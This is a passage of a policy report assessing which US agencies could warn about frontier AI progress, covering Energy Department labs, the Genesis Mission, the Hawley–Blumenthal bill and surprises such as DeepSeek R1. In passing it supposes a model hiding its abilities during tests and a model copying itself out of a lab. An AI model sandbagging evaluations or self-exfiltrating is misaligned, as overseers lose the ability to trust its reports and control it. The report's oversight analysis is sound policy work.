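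After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about reactors, medicine or policy. It kept the list's level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's staff to read. They used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Because the NNSA couldn't share all its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, Anthropic made up test conversations and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

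According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so probably only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none out of 80. In real use, the classifier did flag some conversations about events in the Middle East that Anthropic recognised as harmless after a further check.

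The project shows that government weapons scientists and an AI company can work together without either giving up its secrets. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories could warn of AI progress. The tests covered only dangerous nuclear knowledge, and Anthropic had already released both models that Axios named. A model could also become far better at programming or research without learning anything new about bombs, and a test of nuclear knowledge would miss the improvement.

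OpenAI had Los Alamos help assess the biological risks of its most advanced models, using scientists who do physical experiments. In describing a wider partnership with the laboratories, OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used its models for nuclear security and advise on safety. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Los Alamos National Laboratory said the model was o3 and Venado was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world.

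When a model runs on a classified government machine, testers can ask it about secret subjects and run long experiments. According to OpenAI, laboratory scientists also try its models on problems in their own fields and send back structured comments. Someone who has spent 20 years on plasma physics can spot a wrong answer that a general test would miss. But the laboratories mostly see finished models, because they have become important customers of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had released o3 to the public about four months before the announcement, and Anthropic has also rolled out Claude at Livermore.

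### Would weapons expertise carry over?

Nuclear analysts work with settled physics. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing it takes reactors or long rows of centrifuges, which use a lot of power and leave traces. Analysts who know how much material a country has can estimate the maximum number of bombs it could build. Even with that advantage, American experts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb.

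AI has no equivalent of that ceiling. An analyst who learned that a Chinese company had used 100,000 chips for four months could estimate the size of the training run fairly well. But no accepted theory would let the analyst predict from that estimate whether the model could run a laboratory by itself.

Some of the laboratories' skills would carry over well. Their engineers buy, power and cool enormous computers, so they could judge whether a building in a satellite photograph looked like an AI training center and roughly how much computing it might hold. Sandia's chip specialists could examine a foreign processor. Weapons analysts are used to incomplete and misleading evidence, so they ought to be better than most at finding other explanations for it.

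Judging a frontier model's general abilities is a different job. It requires people who have trained such models, know how a developer might inflate a test score, and can tell whether a model has improved or was just given better instructions. The laboratories have AI researchers, but most of them apply AI to scientific problems. The laboratories also have less computing power for AI than they would like. Tech Policy Press reported that Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. NNSA (2026) has announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. These should help with testing, but the laboratories would probably still struggle to find out what is possible by training a model as strong as the companies' best.

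### The Genesis Mission

The department has spent the past year trying to speed up AI. Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 through Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project and promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". It directs the Energy Secretary to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The president's science adviser provides general leadership, and Gil runs the mission from the department.

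The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reported that the mission's first-year portfolio had reached 297 projects by October 2026, and announced $159 million for 12 of them. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The NNSA also uses AI for weapons-related work. In June, NNSA (2026) promoted Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its staff designed with AI and brought to flight testing much faster and more cheaply than usual.

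Genesis could be a good source of evidence about AI progress. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7 percent growth a year. If careful measurements showed productivity rising by 50 percent in a year across fields as different as particle physics and enzyme design, AI would almost certainly have made a large general advance. The Energy Secretary must also report on the mission to the president every year, through the science adviser and the budget director, and include measurable scientific advances. But the order doesn't require the report to explain what those advances show about AI, and a department that wants its program to succeed may overstate them.

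The greater worry is that Gil would weigh bad news against his own program. Suppose Livermore scientists found that a company's model was hiding its abilities during tests. Gil might pass the warning on at once, but he would have to consider that it might delay projects he had praised in public and annoy a company he depended on.

Asking the Energy Department to promote AI and also warn about it would recreate a milder version of a conflict that Congress dealt with in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought the promotion was weakening the regulation. Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department three years later. The conflict over AI would be milder because a warning agency makes no rules.

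An AI warning unit would also have to compete with Genesis for money. Most of the mission's funding comes from the department's ordinary budget, according to the think tank IFP. Gil disputes accounts of his office diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, supports the mission but complained that the administration had "fired world-class scientists" and proposed cutting the Office of Science by 7 percent (AIP).

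### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would give the department much more power over AI companies. The Energy Secretary would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day.

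The program would offer classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to get around a model's safeguards. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a recommended plan for how the government should oversee advanced AI, and update it every year. The plan would cover automated AI development, models that copy themselves, and the chance that tested systems could approach superintelligence. The program would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

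The bill bans release only if the developer has not taken part in the testing or has not supplied what the Secretary asked for. It sets no pass mark, so a model could do very badly in the tests and still be released. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a stricter ban, under which a model could not be released until it met safety criteria.

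The great strength of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for warning is that federal officials could demand the model itself, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on outside evaluators. Their bill also counts anyone who takes steps to start a large training run as a developer, so officials could ask questions months before release. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a model that a company kept for its own researchers, because the system must be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The company could argue that an internal model isn't, but the senators could fix this by adding a sentence to the bill.

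Senators Hawley and Blumenthal argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The best argument for choosing the Energy Department is that testers need weapons secrets to judge some of those risks, and its laboratories already have the secrets, the secure buildings and the computers.

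Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted the White House's general objection that regulation could slow innovation and help China. That objection has some force against a bill that lets an official delay a release by asking for more documents. A more specific danger is that the laboratories would hold copies of the world's most valuable models, which could be stolen. President Clinton reorganised the department's intelligence work in 1998 because he feared that China had penetrated the weapons laboratories, and a presidential advisory board titled its report on their security "Science at its Best, Security at its Worst". Security may have improved a good deal since then, but companies could reasonably ask for proof. Letting testers use a model on the developer's own machines would avoid most of the risk, though the developer could then see the tests.

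The definitions would also cause problems. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any behavior that goes against an AI system's instructions, which would cover a chatbot answering in French when the user asked for English. The list of harmful incidents includes the erosion of civil liberties and "healthy labor markets", subjects on which nuclear physicists have no special knowledge. The definition of "artificial superintelligence" is closer to what most people call AGI, because it requires a system only to match people in most fields, though the system must also be able to work alone for long periods and change itself in ways that escape control.

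The bill also provides no money. An earlier bill, which AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* summarises, would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years for AI research and risk evaluation, but it died with the last Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal would require the Secretary to report to Congress but not to the president, even when the matter is urgent.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on their bill since the day they introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill lapses on 3 January, like the House bills.

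### Obstacles to a lead role

Energy secretaries sit in the cabinet, but they usually aren't present when a president decides what to do about AI. The June order on frontier models does not name the department, and NSPM-11 mainly directs it to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A scientist at Argonne with alarming news would probably have to convince the laboratory's managers, then the department's headquarters, then the Secretary, and then the White House.

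The weapons laboratories have an unusually good route to the president. Every year the directors of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia must assess whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable. The law requires the secretaries of energy and defense to forward these assessments to the president unchanged, though they can add comments. Congress could copy this arrangement for AI, which would protect an unwelcome finding better than anything ODNI or CAISI now has. The new law would also have to let the directors write to the president whenever they saw something urgent.

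Most laboratory staff are contractors. They can write an excellent assessment, but a federal official has to commit the government to it and answer for it if it is wrong. Even the department's rules on intelligence work apply to the laboratories through their contracts. Under a Department of Energy order, a contracting officer must first try to get the laboratory's operator to agree to the rules and, if that fails, consult lawyers and other officials before imposing them. Getting a new duty to warn through that process at several laboratories could take a long time.

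The laboratories are also scattered across the country and answer to different parts of the department. From 2000 the department had two counterintelligence offices, one under the Secretary and one under the head of the NNSA. In 2002 the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the split caused inefficiency and made it unclear who was accountable, and Congress later abolished the NNSA's office. An AI warning program could easily end up divided in the same way, with model testing at the NNSA, work on foreign AI in the intelligence office and most of the AI research under Gil.

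Hiring would be difficult as well. Livermore offered its senior technology analyst between $202,500 and $256,824 a year, which is good pay for a government laboratory but far below what an experienced researcher can earn at OpenAI or Anthropic. The job requires a security clearance open only to American citizens, which rules out many of the people who build frontier models. Candidates must also pass a drug test and may have to leave their phones outside. People accept these conditions for work they can't do anywhere else, such as designing weapons, but the best place to study frontier AI is inside a company that builds it.

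### As lead, and as support for another lead

| Test | As lead | As technical support |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | Fair. The laboratories are excellent on weapons and large computers but unproven on general AI progress. | Strong. They can check particular dangers, run secret tests and estimate the size of foreign computing projects. |
| Access to AI companies | Fair. OpenAI and Anthropic work with them voluntarily, mostly on finished models. | Fair on their own, and better if the lead agency brings them unreleased models. |
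| Links to policymakers | Weak. Most findings would pass through several layers of a department with its own AI program to promote. | Fair. The intelligence office already connects them to the other agencies, and the lead would take the warning to the president. |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the laboratories strong access, but their link to the president would remain weak, and the department would still be promoting Genesis. The laboratories are therefore a poor choice to lead, but they are probably the best technical support available for questions that involve weapons, physics or the size of a computing project.

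The lead agency would have to pay for that support. If it asked for help only in emergencies, it would get whichever scientists were free. A standing contract could keep a small team at Livermore and Los Alamos working on AI all year, with access to intelligence reports and CAISI's test results. The team could practise by assessing models whose abilities were already known, so the lead agency would have some idea of how far to trust its assessments of unfamiliar models.

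The laboratories' independence would also need protecting. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories have the legal status of federally funded research centers, the kind that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as independent assessors, but they now rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own research. The team that assesses a company's model should therefore have no part in the laboratory's partnership with that company, and should report directly to the lead agency, not through Genesis's managers.

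## Would a joint or new body do better than any one agency?

No existing candidate passes all three tests alone. CAISI has the testers, the NSA has the intercepts, the Energy Department has the weapons scientists and the NIC has a route to the president. The government could combine them or build a new body that draws on them all. The intelligence agencies have some relevant experience, because for about three decades they had an official whose whole job was warning.

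### The officer for warning

The NIC created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 1979, according to *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018). The officer had to look for coming surprises in every region and subject that the other officers covered.

In 1992 Robert Gates, by then Director of Central Intelligence, asked a task force whether this arrangement still made sense after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), which drew on 47 expert witnesses, reports that staff at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the congressional intelligence committees praised the officer's work as often insightful and ahead of events. But it also calls the post a "token approach" to warning. The task force found that the officer lacked firm operational responsibilities,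 and that the post had become a substitute for a government-wide warning program when it should have coordinated one.

The DCI Task Force blamed this partly on the directive that set up the system. The directive divided the work among many officials below the Director, which left overall accountability "open-ended". The task force wanted one accountable person, with the rank of vice chair of the NIC, and a small warning unit in each major agency with direct access to the agency's leaders. The units would meet the NIC's regional officers at least monthly and issue a warning document after each meeting. A vice chair who thought the agencies' joint assessment was incomplete or misleading could add a separate one.

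The members also believed that every major warning failure of the previous fifty years happened because agencies did not put together information they already had, rather than because they simply lacked it. This may be less true of AI, since much of the missing information is inside companies that no agency can search.

The post lasted until 2011, when warning became the job of all analysts, according to Weinbaum and colleagues. Around that time James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, was cutting functions "not required by law or executive order" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*). The post had little protection against such cuts because its duties came from an earlier director's directive.

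### Specialists or everyone?

Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for decades, thought the work needed unusual people. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) lists initiative, a willingness to risk being wrong and indifference to rewards among the qualities she looked for. Gentry and Gordon, two scholars of warning whom Proctor also discusses, agree that few people are good at the work.

Proctor, a research fellow from the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, argues that nobody has shown how these qualities differ from those of any good analyst. He thinks warning analysts differ in their frame of mind. Most analysts try to work out what is most likely to happen, while a warning analyst asks what else could happen and how bad it would be. Many people could learn to do this, but an analyst who has just reached a conclusion is poorly placed to challenge it.

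In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) traces this to an assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. So many analysts shared the assumption that they rarely examined it. Charles Allen, then the officer for warning, told senior officials about a week beforehand that the attack was coming. The case supports both sides of the dispute, because a warning specialist saw what the regional experts had missed, but senior officials discounted what he told them.

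India's nuclear tests of 1998 surprised the agencies in a similar way. The new government had campaigned on a promise to resume testing, but analysts failed to anticipate that it would do so quickly. Admiral David Jeremiah's official review recommended bringing in outside experts whenever an event such as a change of government made old assumptions doubtful. An analyst who has written for three years that Chinese labs trail American ones by several months could easily fail to anticipate the first Chinese lab to take the lead.

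Weinbaum and colleagues report the objection that a separate warning office depends too much on the personality of whoever runs it, and that other analysts may leave warning to it. They also report the reply that if every analyst is responsible for warning, nobody is accountable when warning fails. They find both positions reasonable, but consider organisation less important than the data analysts collect and how quickly they can interpret it.

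Jack Davis, who joined the CIA in 1956, proposed a compromise (Davis 2003). Ordinary analytic units would do most of the warning, since they have the sources, the subject knowledge and the contacts with policymakers. The officer for warning would still write independent warnings, and would also temporarily host analysts from other units, because it is uncomfortable to argue within one's own unit that one's colleagues are wrong. Proctor is less hopeful about the ordinary units, because they have to keep up with the day's news, their managers often reward the number of reports an analyst publishes, and they need a settled view to give their readers.

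Making warning everyone's job would probably work even worse for AI than it usually does. Most intelligence analysts know little about how models work, and many of the officials who do know are in Commerce or Energy, where nobody has told them that warning is part of their job. Some office needs to specialise in it. But the 1992 review casts doubt on whether one officer with a few assistants would be enough, especially if the agencies with the evidence can ignore them.

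### Six possible arrangements

Several of these arrangements come from published proposals, most of which leave some practical questions open. Where they do, the table gives what the design would most naturally require.

| Arrangement | Who holds the raw data | Who signs the warning | Who can dissent | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint center | The agencies, whose staff at the center can search their own systems | The center's director | Any agency that lends staff | A presidential order to open, and a law to last |
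| Lead agency with binding duties on the others | Each agency, which must send its findings to the lead by a deadline | The head of the lead agency | Any agency that supplies evidence | An executive order that also covers civilian departments |
| Foreign and domestic leads | Intelligence agencies for foreign AI, CAISI for American AI | Each lead, for its own half | Each lead, about the other's half | An order to exchange findings |
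| AI Observatory | The Observatory, if it gets a right to the data | Its head | Other agencies, if the founding order lets them | An order for a small office, and a law for company data and a secure budget |
| White House operations center | Agencies and companies, with copies at the center | The national security adviser or a senior deputy | Agencies, but only by custom | An order, plus the Defense Production Act for company data |
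| CIA | The CIA for its own espionage, with other agencies holding the rest | The CIA director | Other intelligence agencies, if the warning goes through the NIC | An order for foreign AI, and a new law for American AI |

### A joint center

One option that the Federation of American Scientists drew from its 2025 roundtable at the Capitol is a hub for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Its staff would collect reports of threats, analyse new risks and support exercises across the government, but would not control AI development. Participants worried that the government's efforts were fragmented and that information moved poorly between national security and civilian agencies. The Federation offers the idea for discussion and does not claim that individual participants endorsed it.

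Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that behaves suspiciously like an unreleased American one. At a joint center, an NSA analyst could search for intercepted messages about a theft that afternoon. A colleague from CAISI could check whether the two models make the same unusual mistakes, and an FBI agent could find out whether the American developer had reported a break-in. An engineer from Oak Ridge could judge whether the Chinese company had enough computing power to train such a model alone. If the four worked in separate buildings, they would need several formal requests to carry out the same checks, and somebody would first have to suspect a theft.

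The counterterrorism center's legal basis would need changing before anyone copied it for AI. The 2004 law that established the center excludes intelligence that is exclusively about domestic terrorism. Under an equivalent rule, an AI center could study a stolen American model but not one that had become dangerous in California. Without the rule, intelligence officers would examine American companies' private work, which many companies and members of Congress would oppose. CAISI's staff could instead keep the company data in their own system at the center and show their intelligence colleagues only the findings needed for a warning. This would be clumsy, but companies might accept it.

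### A lead agency with binding duties

Clapper, whose office dropped the post for warning, appointed national intelligence managers for every region and major topic, according to *Change and Continuity*, a history on the CIA's website. Each manager was accountable for everything the intelligence agencies did in one region or on one topic, including collection, analysis, budgets and training. The agencies kept their own programs, and the manager's job was to guide and coordinate them.

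An AI manager could do the same for warning without hiring hundreds of people. But a manager under the Director has authority only over intelligence work, which CAISI and most of the Energy Department's scientists don't do, so the president would have to bind the civilian departments by executive order. The order might give CAISI two days to pass on a surprising test result, require the NSA to answer the lead's questions within a week, and require Energy to keep a small team available.

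This could start within weeks, and specialists could stay with their tools and colleagues. Its main weakness is that an agency can meet a deadline without being helpful. If CAISI sent a two-page summary of a month-long test, the lead might not know what the testers had left out. The warning units that the 1992 task force wanted in each agency would help, because the lead could call someone who knew the details. The arrangement would also last only as long as presidents wanted it to. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which set a similar deadline, lasted less than two years.

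### Two leads, one foreign and one domestic

The government could also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of warning about foreign AI and CAISI in charge of warning about American AI. This is close to how it divides the work now, so it would cause the least disruption. It would also keep intelligence agencies away from American companies, which already have agreements with CAISI.

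In 2001, the separation between foreign intelligence and domestic law enforcement made it harder to follow the 9/11 hijackers. The 9/11 Commission responded by calling for a central authority to coordinate the 16 organisations that then made up the intelligence community (Congressional Research Service, 2019), partly to get them to share information.

Two leads would create a similar boundary in AI, and many of the important questions would cross it. The Director's analysts might report that a Chinese lab had made a sudden breakthrough while CAISI knew, from private testing, that an American lab had made the same one six months earlier. Even if the two offices exchanged findings every week, someone would still have to tell the president what the findings meant together. If the leads disagreed, the president's staff would have to settle a technical argument that both offices were better equipped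 to judge.

### The AI Observatory

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a plan the consultancy Gladstone AI produced for the State Department, proposes a new office, the AI Observatory, as its first action. The office would monitor advanced AI and keep the government's view of the field "up-to-date and reliable". The executive branch could set it up in the plan's first phase, which covers one to three years. The plan followed thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in government and industry. It does not represent the department's views.

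The Observatory would do only part of a warning agency's job. Harris and colleagues put the choice of warning signs in a separate part of their plan, a framework of "indications and warnings" for AI incidents, which also covers contingency plans. An interagency task force would oversee interim safety rules, and Congress would later create a regulator with the power to license AI development. Keeping the Observatory separate from the regulator should make companies less wary of it. But someone would still have to pass the Observatory's findings to the people with the contingency plans, and in the published summary Harris and colleagues don't name an official to do that or a department to house the Observatory.

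The case for the Observatory was also stronger in early 2024, when CAISI's predecessor had only just begun work and a new office would have duplicated little. A new observatory would now probably begin by recruiting CAISI's best people, which might leave the government with two weak offices instead of one fairly good one. Harris and colleagues accept that existing offices could take on some of the functions they describe.

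An older proposal shows a different risk, that a broad mandate could draw attention away from AI. SCSP's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* called for a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center to serve as an economic "nerve center" for policymakers, covering finance and trade competition as well as technology. That breadth would help its analysts understand the money behind an AI project, but if a foreign bank collapsed, most of them would turn to the bank and few would still be following AI training runs.

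### A center in the White House

*Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), advice to the Trump administration from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes an AI Operations Center to monitor AGI. A senior member of the National Security Council's staff would coordinate its creation. The center would follow the most advanced models around the clock and assess their risks as they emerge. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and ODNI would take part, and the center would work alongside TRAINS, the testing task force that CAISI chairs.

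The Foundation for American Innovation argued mainly that officials can learn from the newest models which abilities will later spread. As computing gets cheaper, abilities that only a few American companies have today will appear in models that anyone can download. Officials who know what those companies' systems can do would have some time to prepare. The Foundation proposed getting this information through the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's short-lived reporting rule. It also wanted a new version of that rule that would apply to models based on what they can do instead of how much computing was used to train them.

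This is the only proposal for a new or joint body that could use existing law to get company data. That authority would be less secure than a new statute, because companies could challenge it in court and Congress has to keep renewing the act. The center would also have the best access to the president of any arrangement here. For example, a duty officer who learned at midnight that a model had copied itself out of a laboratory could wake the national security adviser.

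Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy have proposed a more general warning office in the same place. Their small team would sit outside the intelligence community and look for new threats across all departments, with a deliberately vague mandate. Proctor sees why a team close to the president could spot new dangers and be listened to. But he finds it unclear how such a team would follow a known threat for years, or manage one that had become a crisis. He also expects it to have most of the problems that warning offices have had inside the intelligence agencies.

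Staffing would be one problem for a White House office. Each new president replaces many of the people at the White House, and those who stay spend much of their time on the current emergency. The office would also find it awkward to issue a warning that reflected badly on the president's AI policy. At the National Intelligence Council, an agency that disagrees can put its objection in a footnote, but the National Security Council's staff have no comparable custom.

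### The CIA

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in July 2025 that the agency was preparing for AGI, though it was "still unclear" when it might arrive. He told The Washington Times (2025) that AGI could be "a true game changer" for intelligence and national security. The agency's science and technology directorate, its research laboratories and In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups on behalf of intelligence agencies, were all looking at different ways someone might build it, but Ellis would not give details.

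The CIA has several strengths for warning about foreign AI. It recruits spies, who can report conversations between a Chinese lab's managers that the NSA cannot intercept. Its analysts work with every kind of source and already write most of the president's daily briefing. It runs AI models on its classified networks, so its staff get some practical sense of what the models can do. Trump also listens to its director, John Ratcliffe.

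But Ellis conceded that the intelligence agencies had not been good enough at watching technological and economic targets, and that fixing this would take a change in culture. Recruitment may be part of the problem. According to SCSP, security rules kept many qualified people who had lived in China out of intelligence work, and those are some of the people most likely to understand a Chinese AI company. Much of what Ellis described was also about the CIA's own use of AI, such as translating faster and helping officers plan operations, and getting better at that would not necessarily teach the agency to predict where AI is going.

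The larger obstacle is the legal limit on the CIA's domestic work. The agency may learn something about start-ups from In-Q-Tel's investments, but most of those companies don't train the largest models. Congress could in theory give the CIA a right to developers' reports, but CAISI could receive the same reports with far less controversy. The CIA would be poorly suited to the whole job, though it would be valuable in a joint body and could run the foreign half of a divided system.

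### Does shared responsibility mean none?

Critics of a joint center can point to Christmas Day 2009, when a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned American diplomats about him a month earlier, and the government had other relevant intelligence. Analysts at both the National Counterterrorism Center and the CIA could have connected this information, but neither group did. The center had been created more than five years earlier to make exactly such connections. Afterwards, President Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to assign specific responsibility for following up leads on serious threats.

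Dispersed warning has a poor record too. Weinbaum and colleagues list several surprises from the years after the intelligence community no longer had an officer for warning, including Russia's seizure of Crimea and the Islamic State's capture of Mosul. In each case, some part of the community maintained that it had given warning. Some policymakers complained that the warning came too late to guide them, or that they had no workable response. If one official had signed a dated warning and recorded the reply, it would at least have been easier to tell who was right.

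Responsibility in a joint body can be clear, but it will tend to be unclear unless the founding order names who signs each warning and who must answer it. Davis concludes from the public record that before September 11 intelligence agencies warned of a major terrorist attack, and that policymakers received the warning and believed it. They still did not fund the defences it implied, and a better-organised center would not have changed that by itself.

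Davis's remedy was to involve policymakers in warning from the start. They would help choose the subjects and indicators, so that a warning would partly reflect their own thinking. He pointed to Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers produce assessments together. For AI, the Commerce Secretary might agree in advance that a certain result on a test of automated research would trigger a meeting, which would make the result harder to dismiss later.

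Officials who help choose the indicators may avoid ones that could embarrass them. Davis acknowledged that policymakers had dominated analysts over Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s, and he wanted leaders not to tolerate such abuse. But leaders may be the ones pressuring analysts, so a written right of dissent, with copies of any dissent sent to Congress, would be more dependable.

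### How long would a new body take?

Creating a new coordinating body can take a very long time. In 1955, a study for Congress first suggested freeing the head of the CIA to coordinate all the intelligence agencies, according to the *History* published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Later studies kept returning to the idea, but Congress didn't create a Director of National Intelligence until 2004, after the September 11 attacks. The new office then struggled to earn trust. Eoyang and Peritz (2011), in *Fix—Not Nix—The ODNI*, observed that presidents in a crisis still relied on the Pentagon, the FBI and the CIA, and had rarely if ever turned to ODNI. They blamed faulty wording in the 2004 law, which suggests that the office's powers were a bigger problem than how new it was.

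Joint centers can open much faster because they borrow their staff. President George W. Bush announced the counterterrorism center's predecessor in January 2003, and it began work that May. The attempted bombing in 2009 suggests that working well together took longer. Dennis Blair, who was Director of National Intelligence during that attempt, told the Senate in *Prepared Statement of Dennis C. Blair* (2011) that the agencies had put their full resources into pursuing Osama bin Laden for a decade. He called the hunt the most urgent national security mission, with a clear objective and the highest priority. Warning about AI has a much vaguer target, so analysts could find it harder to agree on what to look for.

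Borrowed staff are also easy to lose, as the cuts at ODNI in 2026 showed. A law offers only partial protection. The 2004 act provided for both the counterterrorism center and the counterproliferation center, but the counterproliferation center still lost most of its work in 2025. If Congress wanted an AI center to last, the law creating it would have to specify a minimum staff and a budget.

Companies would also need time to trust a new body. Their testing agreements are with CAISI, so a new center that wanted its own access would have to negotiate a new agreement with each developer, probably before the companies knew which other agencies would see the results. If CAISI joined the center and kept its agreements, the center could have useful evidence on its first day, as long as the companies let CAISI share it.

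## How would each candidate have handled recent AI surprises?

An office's legal powers and staff numbers only partly predict how well it would handle the unexpected. Three AI surprises since the start of 2025 offer a rougher but more practical test. In each, people outside government saw important signs early, so a warning agency would have had to learn of those signs from them and alert someone who could act.

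### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

DeepSeek, which belongs to a hedge fund, released R1 on the day Trump returned to office. R1 is a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Much of what outsiders know about the months before the release comes from an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

- 2023: Chinese media published glowing profiles of the new company, including details of its plan to build AGI.
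- Autumn 2024: Some Pentagon employees reportedly began using its chatbot.
- December 2024: DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it built R1.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1. According to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), the company reported that R1 compared well with leading Western models at a fraction of the cost.
- 27 January: Trump called the release a "wake-up call" after American technology shares fell sharply.
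- 28 January: The Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", TechNode (2025) reported. The president's press secretary said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025).

No public source shows which agency learned about DeepSeek first. The Pentagon employees are the earliest known users in the government, but nothing suggests they told their superiors what the chatbot could do. Senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, had the same impression of the new administration. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but never gave a proper warning. That is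 plausible, but outsiders would see much the same thing if the agencies had given a classified warning that nobody read.

Officials did have one relevant estimate, which came from OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told The Washington Times (2025) that the company had informed National Security Council and Energy Department officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. This may have been about right, since OpenAI had previewed o1, the model DeepSeek compared R1 with, in September 2024, four months before R1 appeared. The estimate meant that a rival would catch up with o1 by early spring 2025 at the latest, though officials could have taken it as reassuring.

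Most of the candidates could have given some warning without espionage. CAISI's predecessor could have downloaded DeepSeek's V3 in December and tested it before R1 came out. But it had barely a month, and CAISI did not publish its first study of DeepSeek until the following September. Energy Department engineers could have questioned DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.6 million. The NIC's analysts could have followed local subsidies. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offers AI developers computing vouchers worth up to about $34 million a year in total, which is a good reason to watch the companies there.

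The NIC's analysts would then have needed to ask American researchers whether DeepSeek's methods were any good. The procedures for doing this are onerous, according to The Cipher Brief, because the agencies treat a direct approach to an American company as collecting foreign intelligence. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone had already shocked the national security community in 2023, when the company released it during the US commerce secretary's visit to Beijing, according to an interview on DeepSeek in The Cipher Brief.

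### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic told the government about its Mythos model before it told the public, so officials had a much better start than with DeepSeek.

- November 2025: The UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.
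- February 2026: Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a notable jump in hacking ability.
- Before 7 April: Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model and gave it to about 40 organisations so that they could repair their software.
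- 17 April: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.
- 21 April: Axios reported that CISA still had no access to Mythos. The NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it.
- June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and Commerce then restricted two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

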